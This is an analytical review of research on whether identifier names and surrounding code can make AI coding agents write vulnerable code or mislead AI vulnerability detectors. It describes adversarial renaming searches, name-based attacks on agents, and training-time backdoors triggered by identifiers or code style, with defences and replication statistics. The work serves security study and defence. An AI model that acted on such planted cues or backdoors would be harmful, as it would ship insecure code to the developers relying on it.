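A search for harmful names can succeed more than half the time even if a typical renaming has almost no effect. If only one renaming in 5,000 did harm, a programmer's risk from a single renaming would be 0.02%, but a search that made 4,000 attempts would still succeed 55% of the time, which is close to the average in the experiment. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real attempts were not independent and some tasks are more fragile than others.

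The need for thousands of requests matters to a team wondering whether its own names are dangerous, but it doesn't protect against a determined attacker, who can automate the requests and needs only one success.

The bug attacks needed far fewer attempts. On MBPP+, the search broke almost every correct answer by Llama 3.1 8B after an average of 22 requests, so perhaps one renaming in 20 was harmful. Ordinary renamings evidently broke code from small 2024 models fairly often. Against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the search needed about 235 requests per attack on the same problems and failed to break many of the answers.

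Štorek and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with more randomness in its choice of tokens. The success rate for vulnerabilities rose to 82.5%, which they take as a sign that randomness makes models more susceptible. But a model with this randomness will sometimes write vulnerable code even with the original names, and an average of 1,456 requests gives it many chances to do so. The researchers did not repeat the original prompt just as often and count the vulnerable answers, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

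To measure the typical effect, researchers must choose the new names in advance and count improvements as well as harm. *SecDrift* came close to this when it replaced neutral terms with those of another industry, and it found a difference of less than one percentage point. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports a more worrying result from a much smaller test. It describes ten cases in which models trained to repair vulnerabilities had produced a correct fix. After natural renamings, such as `len` to `size`, the models failed in 40% to 70% of the cases. In one, changing only `plenbytes` to `nbytes` made a model omit the check that prevented a program from reading beyond its memory. These were older, specialised models, and the test could not reveal improvements because it included only cases where they had first succeeded.

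### Tests on coding agents from 2026

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on six current agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. In the test scenario, a developer downloads a Python file from a stranger and asks an agent to complete it. The researchers took files from popular GitHub projects and removed the lines that static analysis had flagged as risky, leaving gaps for the agents to fill. They then searched for names that would suggest an insecure solution was normal in the project, for example because somebody had already checked the data.

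The researchers compared these targeted names with random names and neutral names. An attack counted as successful if either of two analysers, Bandit or Semgrep, found the intended flaw in the completed file. All six agent programs used the same mid-sized model, Qwen 3.5 27B.

| Agent program | Targeted names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
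| Codex | 24.7% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| mini-swe-agent | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Aider | 56.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| OpenHands | 23.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that identifiers alone can change the security of code that agents write. Random names did less harm than targeted ones, which suggests that the meaning of the names matters, unlike in the examples from *XOXO*. If unfamiliar names did harm only by making the model less certain, both kinds should have done about the same amount.

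The size of the effect is less certain. Chang and colleagues report a rate of zero for the original files, but they kept only files on which an agent had avoided the flaw in all ten attempts. A file that leads to the flaw 10% of the time would pass this screening 35% of the time. Rerunning the original files would probably have produced some flaws, so the 6.6% rate for neutral names may not reflect any harm from renaming.

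The search also favours the targeted names, because it made up to ten rounds of changes and kept a set of names only after a trial run had produced the flaw. The 31.1% success rate excludes files for which the search found no such names, so the rate for an arbitrary file would be lower. The figure is still closer to everyday risk than those in *XOXO*, because each attempt began with a fresh session and the names had to work repeatedly.

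The agent program made a large difference even with the same model. Gemma 4 31B wrote the intended flaw in 75.0% of attempts with OpenCode, 30.0% with Claude Code and 11.8% with Codex. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 5% with OpenCode and 12% with both Claude Code and Codex. These individual rates are unreliable because the OpenCode tests used fewer than seven files per model on average.

Weak cryptography and the unsafe loading of saved data were the easiest flaws to provoke. Cross-site scripting, where a page runs code that an attacker has entered as text, was the hardest. Chang and colleagues suggest that the first two need only one familiar library call, while cross-site scripting requires the agent to leave out the text escaping it strongly tends to include. They did not test whether the completed files worked. Some of the flagged code may be harmless, such as an outdated hash function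 used only to name temporary files.

An attacker often does not know which model the victim uses, but names chosen for one model can also work on another. In tests on command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command, such names produced the flaw at least once with another model in 171 of 261 combinations. This is a lenient measure, because one success among all attempts was enough to count.

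Chang and colleagues also ran the attack from *XOXO* on their files, and it succeeded 2.1% of the time. But they limited it to 200 requests, while the original attacks needed an average of at least 2,900. The comparison shows that targeted names are more efficient, but it does not refute the earlier results.

Neither study tested a current flagship model. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra copy insecure code from elsewhere in a project. They did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that an attacker who plants insecure examples would exploit the same behavior. Such examples contain a real flaw that a reviewer or scanner might find. It is unknown whether flagship agents also react to names alone.

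### Names as hidden triggers in training

Other attacks begin earlier, during the model's training. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists two main kinds of trigger in code: special identifiers and dead code, which has no effect on the program's result.

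Early attacks used dead code. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), attackers then moved to identifiers because they are harder for developers and analysis tools to notice. Some of these attacks add a short piece of text to an existing name, and others choose a different name for every program. The same paper reports that backdoors can survive further training by a user on clean data. *AKRASIA* (2026) extends backdoor attacks to code models that write out their reasoning before they answer, with replaced variable names as one kind of trigger.

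The search tool that selects code for a model can contain a backdoor too. For example, it might rank any code with a certain variable name far too highly, so the model receives an insecure example. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) says earlier attacks of this kind work poorly in fully automated systems because the attacker's code does not consistently reach the top of the results.

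A name is hard to use as a trigger because it has to appear in the victim's code. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Poison with Style* by using formatting conventions instead. They trained open models to write vulnerable code whenever the surrounding code followed a particular Python style. Many developers use a tool that applies such a style automatically, so their code would already contain the trigger. Among the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, 68% of those that contained code and accepted contributions enforced a style.

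One poisoned model, based on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, wrote code with inadequate input checks 95% of the time when the trigger style was present. Its scores on ordinary programming tests fell by less than 6%. Tran and colleagues report that the attack withstood several defences, including static analysis of the generated code and further training meant to remove backdoors.

In a backdoor, the attacker creates the link between the trigger and the flaw during training, and almost any recognisable pattern could be the trigger. These results therefore do not show that names or styles can make normal models write vulnerable code. In preliminary tests, Tran and colleagues found that unmodified models did not even recognise code styles reliably. The practical risk arises when a team downloads a model from a source it cannot verify. The team could scan the model before using it. *Detecting Data Poisoning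 in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner that does not need access to the model's internals.

### Defences that act on the context

Scanning a renamed file before an agent reads it does not help. Chang and colleagues tried four static analysers and three AI reviewers, and none reported the intended flaw. This is the correct result, because the file does not contain the flaw yet.

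Štorek and colleagues consider tracking the source of context more promising. An assistant would record which files it used for each answer and who had last changed them. If investigators found a vulnerability, they could then look for other code written with the same context. The records would need a lot of storage, and a company may have retired the model before anyone tries to reproduce the answer. A record of 50 files also would not show which of them changed the result. Chang and colleagues recommend similar records for code from outside the project, but neither team built or tested such a system.

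Another proposal is to process code from different sources separately, so that an untrusted file cannot influence work on trusted code. Štorek and colleagues think this would first require a much better understanding of how models combine information. Separation also conflicts with the purpose of a coding agent, which often needs to use outside libraries in the project's own code.

An assistant could also replace all names with neutral ones before the model reads the code, but this would remove useful names along with the attacker's. When Chen and colleagues changed the names throughout whole projects, the share of problems that agents solved fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, even though most of the new names were ordinary words.

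Warnings have had mixed results. Chang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability. Across 30 combinations of agent program and model, the attack's average success rate fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 combinations, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. With OpenCode, the warning reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 5% to zero but raised Gemma 4 26B's from 47.5% to 62.5%. A similar sentence worked much better for Wu and colleagues, who tested stronger models. Chang and colleagues suggest that the names make the insecure choice look like an accepted convention, so it doesn't appear to conflict with the warning.

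A warning about existing code can also lead an agent to make less use of good examples. In the web-application tests by Sun and colleagues, telling agents to be careful with existing code removed the harm from insecure neighbouring applications for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. But all three agents benefited less from secure neighbouring applications than when they were told to follow the existing style.

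### Training models to resist

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of successful attacks, together with the correct answers. Štorek and colleagues tried it on three small models that judge whether a C function contains a vulnerability. Renaming attacks still succeeded more than 87% of the time against all three. The success rate rose from 93.2% to 99.4% for CodeBERT and from 94.1% to 99.9% for GraphCodeBERT, and fell from 97.8% to 87.4% for CodeT5+. Attacks on CodeT5+ also needed about two and a half times as many requests as before.

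This is weak evidence against the method in general. Even without an attack, these models answered a yes-or-no question correctly only about 62% of the time, so they had little understanding for the method to protect. They also do not write code, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a large model that does.

Other researchers have trained or prompted models to write secure code in the first place. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited three such methods. SVEN steers a model towards secure code by adding learned numbers to its input, SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure and insecure code, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no more flaws. These methods use models that are very old by current standards; the newest are GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Code Llama.

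The audit changed comments, not identifier names. For example, it turned "validate inputs" into "disable input validation" and rewrote instructions as a beginner's questions. A model that obeys a reversed comment is arguably following instructions, so this differs from testing whether a misleading name affects the code. Tessa and colleagues recommend also testing renamed identifiers.

With reversed comments, the share of code classified as secure by static analysis alone fell by about 13 percentage points from 93.7% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder, but rose from 88% to 95% for PromSec. Tests that ran the code gave very different results. The table shows the share of outputs that passed tests for both function and security.

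| Method | Original comments | Reversed comments | Beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The methods performed badly even without an attack. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's original outputs as secure, but 60% of them did not work. Attacks increased the share of outputs that CodeQL rated as secure and reduced the share that worked.

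The paper's summary gives different figures for the share of working, secure code, at 7.0% to 15.5% before the attacks and 3.4% to 17.6% afterwards. By those figures, reversed comments slightly improved two of the three methods. The summary figures cannot be right as described, because they supposedly count only outputs that passed the running tests and also satisfied two analysers and GPT-4o, yet more outputs are reported as passing all these checks than as passing the running tests alone. The figures in the table are safer to rely on, and they support the paper's conclusion that small changes to the text can undo much of the protection.

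### Checking the finished code

A check on the new code can find a vulnerability whether or not somebody manipulated the context. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, Bandit or Semgrep would have caught every successful attack, because the researchers used these two programs to decide which attacks succeeded. They recommend scanning every change an agent makes before it enters the project.

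Scanners will miss some of the flaws that Štorek and colleagues provoked. Code that lacks a check often looks normal, and whether the program needs the check depends on what the application should allow. Copilot's filter failed in the demonstration, perhaps partly because it runs while somebody types and so has very little time. The security tests in CWEval found these flaws because people had written each test for a specific requirement. For the redirect function, a test that submits `attackerswebsiteexample.com` fails whenever the check is too loose, whether the cause is an attacker's renaming, a typo in the prompt or chance.

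## Do names mislead AI tools that look for vulnerabilities?

Scanning finished code for vulnerabilities protects a project only if the scan is based on what the code does. Teams often use an AI model for this, and the names in the code are part of the model's input. If the model relies on a name like `escaped_email` without checking that the value was escaped, it may miss an SQL injection. An alarming name could make it flag harmless code and waste a programmer's time.

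Experiments on models from 2025 found both mistakes, mostly when the misleading name belonged to a function. Meaningless names had less predictable effects. Ordinary benchmarks can hide these problems, because a detector (a model that decides whether code is vulnerable) can rely on names and still get a high score.

### How a detector can score well without finding the flaw

Benchmarks for detectors usually consist of functions from open-source projects. Researchers label a function vulnerable if its programmers later repaired a flaw in it. Many features besides the flaw can correlate with this label. If most of the vulnerable functions happen to process images, a detector can learn to flag anything that mentions `pixel`. This shortcut also works on test functions from the same projects.

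Researchers first noticed such shortcuts in small models trained only to detect vulnerabilities. Risse and Böhme found that changing a program without altering its behaviour made detectors much less accurate, according to *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026). Risse and others later found that classifiers based on word counts performed almost as well as the best methods on common datasets.

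A name that a detector learned in training can help it in one project and mislead it in another. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained small detectors and renamed identifiers only in the test code. When functions were split at random between training and testing, renaming made the detectors worse at ranking functions by risk. When the detectors learned from the video software FFmpeg and ranked functions from the emulator QEMU, renaming slightly improved the ranking. In both cases, a version that used only numerical measures of the code produced the best ranking after renaming.

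AI tools that look for vulnerabilities can also use a function's length as a shortcut. Bian and colleagues studied PrimeVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions in which 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. Ranking functions by length alone worked about as well as a trained CodeBERT model. But a repair usually adds a check, which makes the function longer. When a repair added more than 15% to the length, CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as riskier than the repaired one in only 25.8% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

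Larger models can fail the same way. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 score of 83.7% when the test mixed vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws found. When the researchers replaced the unrelated functions with repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, the model flagged 97.5% of the vulnerable functions, but also 94.4% of the repaired ones.

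Its F1 on this harder test was still 72.7%, but the published rates imply that flagging every function would have scored about the same.

### Equivalent code should get the same verdict

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers are consistent with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct ones. Asgari and colleagues give the example of a program that computes sines. The sine of *x* must equal the sine of π − *x*, so if the program gives different results for the two, it contains an error. Similarly, a team can rename the identifiers in its own code and check whether a detector gives the same result, without first finding out which functions are vulnerable.

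The consistency rate is the share of functions whose verdict stays the same. If *f* is the detector, *xᵢ* a function and *xᵢ′* its renamed version, the rate for *n* functions is:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = f(x_i')\right]$$

The bold 1 stands for one if the two verdicts agree and zero if they differ. Suppose a detector judges 100 functions before and after renaming, with these invented results:

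| Before renaming | After renaming | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The detector is right about 70 of the 100 functions both before and after the renaming, so its accuracy doesn't change. But 40 of its verdicts flip, which makes its consistency rate only 60%. With 70% accuracy both times, that rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, so a study that reports only accuracy can't show whether a detector ignores names.

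A detector that calls everything safe will give the same verdict after every renaming, so a high consistency rate doesn't show that a detector can find vulnerabilities. Testing it on repaired functions as well would reveal this problem, because a repair should change the verdict. Researchers should also run the detector twice on unchanged code, in case its verdicts vary by chance.

A tool's verdict can change after renaming for reasons other than misleading names. The renaming may have accidentally altered what the code does, in which case the new verdict may be correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of defect detection which found that many publicly shared transformations alter code in this way. The model may also have memorised the benchmark and failed to recognise the renamed code. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing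 Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses metamorphic tests to look for such memorisation in models that repair bugs.

### Results with meaningless names

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found that detectors based on language models get worse after renaming and other superficial changes. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest comparisons, suggests that the effect varies more than this implies. The researchers tested 15 models on 565 files with known vulnerabilities. The files were in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. A model succeeded if it reported the right type of flaw. The table shows some of the success rates before and after meaningless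 names replaced the originals.

| Model and language | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Solidity | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3, C | 17% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 24% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Solidity | 78% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, C++ | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1, C | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, C | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 27% | 20% |
| o3-mini, Solidity | 89% | 84% |
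| o3-mini, Python | 14% | 20% |

Most of these rates fell, but two rose. DeepSeek-V3's drop on Solidity is a net loss of about eight of the 128 files, although more verdicts may have flipped. Li and colleagues found that the totals stayed largely the same across all the kinds of change they tried, but some flaws disappeared from the reports and others appeared for the first time. The researchers suggest that the changes sometimes remove misleading cues, so the model focuses more on the flaw.

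Each set of files was small, so chance could explain a difference of a few points. GPT-4o rewrote the files and may have changed more than the names in some of them. Every file contained a flaw, so the experiment measured missed flaws but not false alarms on safe code.

Huang and colleagues included safe code in their tests and made seven kinds of change to the code, such as random function and parameter names, extra comments and code that never runs. The F1 scores of their ordinary detectors fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points. These drops reflect all seven changes together, so changing names alone could have a smaller or larger effect.

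### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even a consistent, correct verdict can rest on a misunderstanding. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to explain their verdicts on 114 real vulnerabilities and the repaired versions. GPT-5 compared the explanations with reference reports and judged them wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but identified a harmless line as the flaw and described the flawed line as good practice, so a programmer who followed its report would have repaired the wrong line.

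Lu and colleagues then tested whether correct explanations stay correct when the code changes. They used 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial examples in which some names and comments give away the answer. They removed these hints and made further changes, including renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Their score resembles F1 but counts an alarm as correct only if its explanation is also correct.

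The average score halved, from 53.5% to 26.8%. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the average fell less, from 62.0% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 69.1% to 22.9% without this hint and from 96.0% to 80.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve, and it did so only with the hint. It correctly explained 79% of the flaws, up from 52%, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct.

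These drops show that the explanations depended heavily on surface features of the code. Comments and structure changed along with the names, so the effect of the names alone cannot be determined from these results.

### Reassuring and alarming names

Misleading names are a harder test than meaningless ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI for code, also tested UniXcoder, a small model trained to detect vulnerabilities, and six large models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. It used C and C++ functions from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. It gave some safe functions names that suggest a vulnerability, and some vulnerable functions names that suggest safety.

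Both alarming and reassuring function names lowered accuracy. Alarming names usually made models flag safe functions. Reassuring names usually made them miss flaws, though GPT-4o and UniXcoder were exceptions. Alarming variable names generally had no effect, which fits the finding from Face/Off that function names influence models' summaries the most.

Another test resembles the case of a function called `sanitize` that sanitises nothing. The researchers added a call to a real cleaning function, such as one that resolves file paths, but in a way that left the vulnerability in place. This also misled the models. However, the test covered only 28 functions, and it added code instead of just changing a name.

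The paper describes giving alarming names to safe functions, but its list of samples puts vulnerable functions in that test and safe ones in the test of reassuring names. The list probably swaps the two groups, since an alarming name on a vulnerable function should have raised accuracy.

The results also show that a high score on unaltered code doesn't guarantee robustness. Gemini had the best such score of the six large models but lost the largest share of its accuracy across the tests, 19.1% on average. GPT-4o lost the least, at 4.4%. UniXcoder had by far the highest score on unaltered code, with an F1 of about 0.85 compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the large models. But it had trained on other functions from BigVul, so it could have learned shortcuts specific to that collection.

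### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to replace the project's names with `func0`, `var0` and so on before running the detector. Two versions that differ only in those names then become identical, so a detector without randomness must give both the same verdict. But consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues tested similarly meaningless names, and their results suggest that GPT-4o would miss more flaws, while o3-mini might find more in Python and fewer in Solidity.

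A team could instead run the detector on both versions and have a person review the functions where the two results differ. In the invented example, this would send 40 of the 100 functions to a reviewer. The detector would be right about 50 of the other 60, or 83%, compared with 70% overall. The ten functions it misjudged both times would still not be reviewed, and the team would have to run every check twice.

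Training detectors on renamed code is another option. *VulnScout-C* (2026), a small detector for C, learns partly from examples with randomly renamed identifiers. The evidence for this approach is modest, because the detectors that Štorek and colleagues trained adversarially were still very easy to mislead.

Huang and colleagues trained their models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In nearly all cases, the seven changes then lowered F1 by at most slightly more than one percentage point. However, Qwen3-8B found only 61% of the flaws in the easier test, down from 84%. In the harder test, it flagged 63% of vulnerable functions and 60% of repaired ones, so it could still hardly tell them apart. It raised far fewer false alarms than before, mainly because it raised fewer alarms of any kind.

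The obvious remedy for a reassuring function name is to show the model what the function does. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) describes a prompt that includes the source code of every function the examined code calls, so a model examining code that calls `sanitize()` can read that function's body. The instructions in *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that review static analysers' warnings, state that the presence of sanitisation does not prove safety and tell the agent to follow the data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it.

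Static analysis can do some of this tracing for the model. *LLMxCPG* (2025) guides a model with a code property graph, a map of a program's structure and data flow. After changes to the code that included random parameter names, LLMxCPG's F1 rose by 2.1% on FormAI, a collection of AI-written C programs. On PrimeVul, it found more of the flaws after the changes, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct.

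Instead of examining code itself, a model can write a static checker to do it. In *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (2026), renaming local variables did not change the number of warnings from these checkers in any of the three cases tested. The checkers were still often wrong. In a separate comparison on 12 cases, their average F1 was between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on the model that refined them, and each run produced 11 to 41 warnings about code that programmers had already repaired.

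Testing attacks on the running program is better at weeding out false alarms caused by alarming names than at finding flaws hidden by reassuring ones. If a detector must support each alarm with a working attack, as in the audit by Deng and colleagues, an alarm based only on a name will usually fail. But when a reassuring name prevents an alarm, nobody attempts an attack. To catch those flaws, a team also has to test functions the detector did not flag, starting with those that handle untrusted input.

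## Do the effects replicate?

A team that renames its functions because of an experiment is assuming that the same effect will occur in its own project. That depends on whether the result holds when the same researchers rerun the experiment, when they use another model, when they change the task, and when another team runs it. A result can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, if the model always picks the most probable token, a rerun will give almost the same answer every time, even if a different prompt would make the effect disappear.

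| Finding | Same experiment again | Another model or group of people | Another task | Another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prefix `secure_` leads agents to add password hashing | 3 of 3 runs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| A search for harmful renamings makes models write vulnerable code | Yes for six open models, not tested for two commercial ones | Yes, all eight | One set of security tasks | Only a much shorter search, which rarely succeeded |
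| Names chosen to suggest a flaw make agents write it | Repeated attempts, reported together | Yes, ten models | Yes, four types of flaw | Not tested |
| Misspelled names and comments make Copilot's code less secure | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Only for single typos, not names |
| Misleading names make models misread code | Not clear | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with different tests |
| Insecure code nearby makes new code less secure | Not clear | Yes | Yes, but the size varies | Yes |
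| A request for secure code makes code more secure | Not clear | Three of four in the largest test | Depends on the flaw | Mixed |
| People understand full words better than single letters | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The effect of nearby code is the best-supported security finding. Pearce and colleagues found it in 2021 with an early version of Copilot, and Sun and colleagues found it again in 2026 with current agents, other programming languages and tests that run the code. Several teams have also shown that misleading names make models misread programs.

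The claims that names alone change the security of new code have much weaker support. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the prefix experiment, and nobody has repeated the attack from *XOXO* at its original scale. *NameTrap* only appeared in October. A successful replication is also more convincing when it comes from new researchers, and the replication of the human naming experiments shared an author with the original.

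### How strong is the evidence for `secure_`?

All three programs with the `secure_` prefix contained password hashing, and none of the other 15 did. Suppose the prefixes had no effect on passwords, and three of the 18 programs would have contained them anyway. There are 816 ways to pick three programs out of 18, and only one of them picks exactly the three with `secure_`. The probability of this result is therefore:

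$$\frac{1}{\binom{18}{3}} = \frac{1}{816} \approx 0.0012$$

This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which counts only results that favour the prefix. The probability is well below the usual 5% threshold, but the comparison relies on 12 programs with other prefixes. The probability rises to 1 in 20, or 5%, if the comparison uses only the three programs without any prefix, and it doubles to 10% if the test also allows for an effect in the opposite direction. No experiment with three runs per group could give a lower probability with this test, because three out of three against none out of three is the most extreme result possible.

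The size of the effect is even less certain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For three successes in three runs, the interval is 29% to 100%, so an agent that adds passwords in only a third of `secure_` projects could plausibly have produced this result. For the three runs without a prefix, the interval is 0% to 71%, which overlaps widely with the first.

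Antimemetic AI describes the experiment as 54 agent tasks, but only 18 runs were independent, because the second and third agents in each run built on what the earlier ones had written. If the first agent adds a password field, the next two will usually keep it. Treating all 54 tasks as independent, with passwords present at every step of the `secure_` runs, would give a probability of about one in five billion, but that figure would be meaningless because the calculation counts the same decision three times.

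The calculation also assumes that the researchers decided to look for password hashing before they saw the programs. Antimemetic AI's summary doesn't mention such a plan. It describes a different feature for each prefix it covers, which suggests that the group read the programs and reported whatever stood out.

Any program has hundreds of features, so some can match a prefix by chance. Suppose 18 programs form six groups of three, and each group shares a prefix. If a feature occurs in three of the 18 programs at random, the probability that those three form one of the groups is 6 in 816, or 1 in 136. Somebody who examined 50 independent features of this kind would have a 31% chance of finding at least one that matched a group exactly.

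Password hashing is an outcome many people would have predicted from the word "secure", unlike the decorators that came with `energetic_`. The "secure" prefix therefore probably did influence these agents. A new experiment, with the outcome specified in advance, would be needed to confirm this and measure how often it happens.

Replications also need to define the outcome carefully. Ong and Vikati (2026) compared how two coding agents handle logins. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, used bcrypt for passwords in all 12 sessions, while Codex, running GPT-5.4, never did. In Python, Codex used PBKDF2, another deliberately slow method, which is built into the language. If a repeat of the prefix experiment searched for the word "bcrypt", it could fail with Codex even if the agent had protected passwords just as well.

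### Which of the 2021 Copilot results survive?

Pearce and colleagues compared 16 altered prompts with one control prompt. Of Copilot's 25 completions for the control, 6 were vulnerable. The table shows the results of two-sided Fisher's exact tests for four of the changes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as unlikely as the observed one if the change had no effect.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions | p-value | p-value corrected for 16 comparisons |
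|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Comment removed | 13 of 25 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Secure database function added | 0 of 18 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 | 0.000005 | 0.00009 |

The p-values need correcting because making 16 comparisons increases the likelihood of a striking result by chance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, up to a maximum of 1. After correction, the effect of the misspellings is no longer statistically significant, but the effect of the vulnerable neighbouring function still is, by a wide margin.

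The secure function's effect compared with the control is not statistically significant after the correction. But the clearest test of the effect of nearby code compares the two added functions directly. If they had the same effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as 17 of 18 against 0 of 18 would be about one in 240 million.

These p-values are still somewhat too low. They were calculated as if each completion were independent, but Copilot offered its suggestions in batches, and the researchers' deduplication left in some near-copies. Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. They had to request every batch by hand, and Copilot limited the number of requests.

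The control is another weak point, because all 16 comparisons use the same 25 completions. If Copilot's true rate of vulnerable code were 25%, a batch of 25 would contain two to ten vulnerable completions about 96% of the time. Most of the 16 results are within that range.

### Do the renaming attacks return?

Štorek and colleagues repeated their attacks five times on each of the six open models, with different random choices in the search. The standard deviation of the success rates (how far they typically lie from their average) was less than two percentage points for ordinary bugs and mostly between four and nine points for vulnerabilities.

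The larger spread is unsurprising because the models' scores before the attack imply that each had only 9 to 13 working, secure answers to attack, so one extra success moves the rate by 8 to 11 points. Repeating the search also does not measure how well the attack would work on other tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, with four successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval is 12% to 74%, about as wide as the range for GPT 4.1. This interval is calculated as if the benchmark's tasks were a random sample of the tasks a programmer might set.

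Five full repeats on commercial models would have cost too much, so Štorek and colleagues repeated the bug attacks five times on samples of 15 problems from each of two benchmarks. The average rates were close to those in the full runs. Claude's were 92% and 94%, compared with 92% and 98% in the full runs, and GPT 4.1's were 76% and 45%, compared with 82% and 41%. They did not repeat the vulnerability attacks on these two models in this way.

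Only one other team, Chang and colleagues, has tested the *XOXO* attack. It succeeded 2.1% of the time in their test, which is roughly what such a short search should produce. If one renaming in 5,000 does harm, as in the earlier illustration, a search of 200 requests would succeed only 4% of the time. Chang and colleagues also used different files and looked for particular flaws, so their test neither confirms nor refutes the original rates.

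The researchers' own attack worked in every variation they tried. It produced the intended flaw with all 30 combinations of three agent programs and ten models. When they wrote the requests in Traditional Chinese instead of English, the average success rate across these combinations rose from 22.3% to 27.7%. The effect varied by program. With the mid-sized Qwen model, Aider's rate fell from 56% to 37%, while OpenCode's rose from 31% to 37%.

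The percentages for Claude Code with the Qwen model imply ten files with ten attempts each. Repeated attempts on one file mostly measure how the agent reacts to that file, so the evidence is closer to ten observations than to 100. Only one file tested weak cryptography. In that file, the agent produced the flaw in 70% of attempts with targeted names and 60% with random names, which is little evidence that the meaning of the names mattered.

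Some of the published totals also look wrong. Aider's rates for the four types of flaw imply that random names succeeded in about 12% of attempts overall, not the published 20%. For mini-swe-agent, the overall rate is 26.7% in both languages, even though one of the four component rates is 30% in one language and 20% in the other, and the other three are the same. Correcting Aider's figure would widen the gap between targeted and random names, so these errors don't weaken the main finding. But another team would need the raw data to resolve them.

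### Models and products change

A replication can fail because the original result was a fluke or because the product has changed. Companies often update a hosted model without changing the name that users see. The Copilot preview that Pearce and colleagues tested had no version number, so nobody can run exactly that experiment again. The researchers saved every completion, so others can still check the analysis.

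The Copilot demonstration in *XOXO* has a similar problem. It worked on versions 1.239 to 1.243, but GitHub has apparently fixed the issue since then, so a failure to reproduce it now would not be evidence against the original result.

When Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the main Copilot study, the overall share of vulnerable suggestions fell by about nine percentage points, but the change varied by task. By their counts for individual tasks, the share fell on 19 of 29, rose on nine and stayed at zero on one. On the three tasks that load saved data from a visitor, it rose from 29% to 61%.

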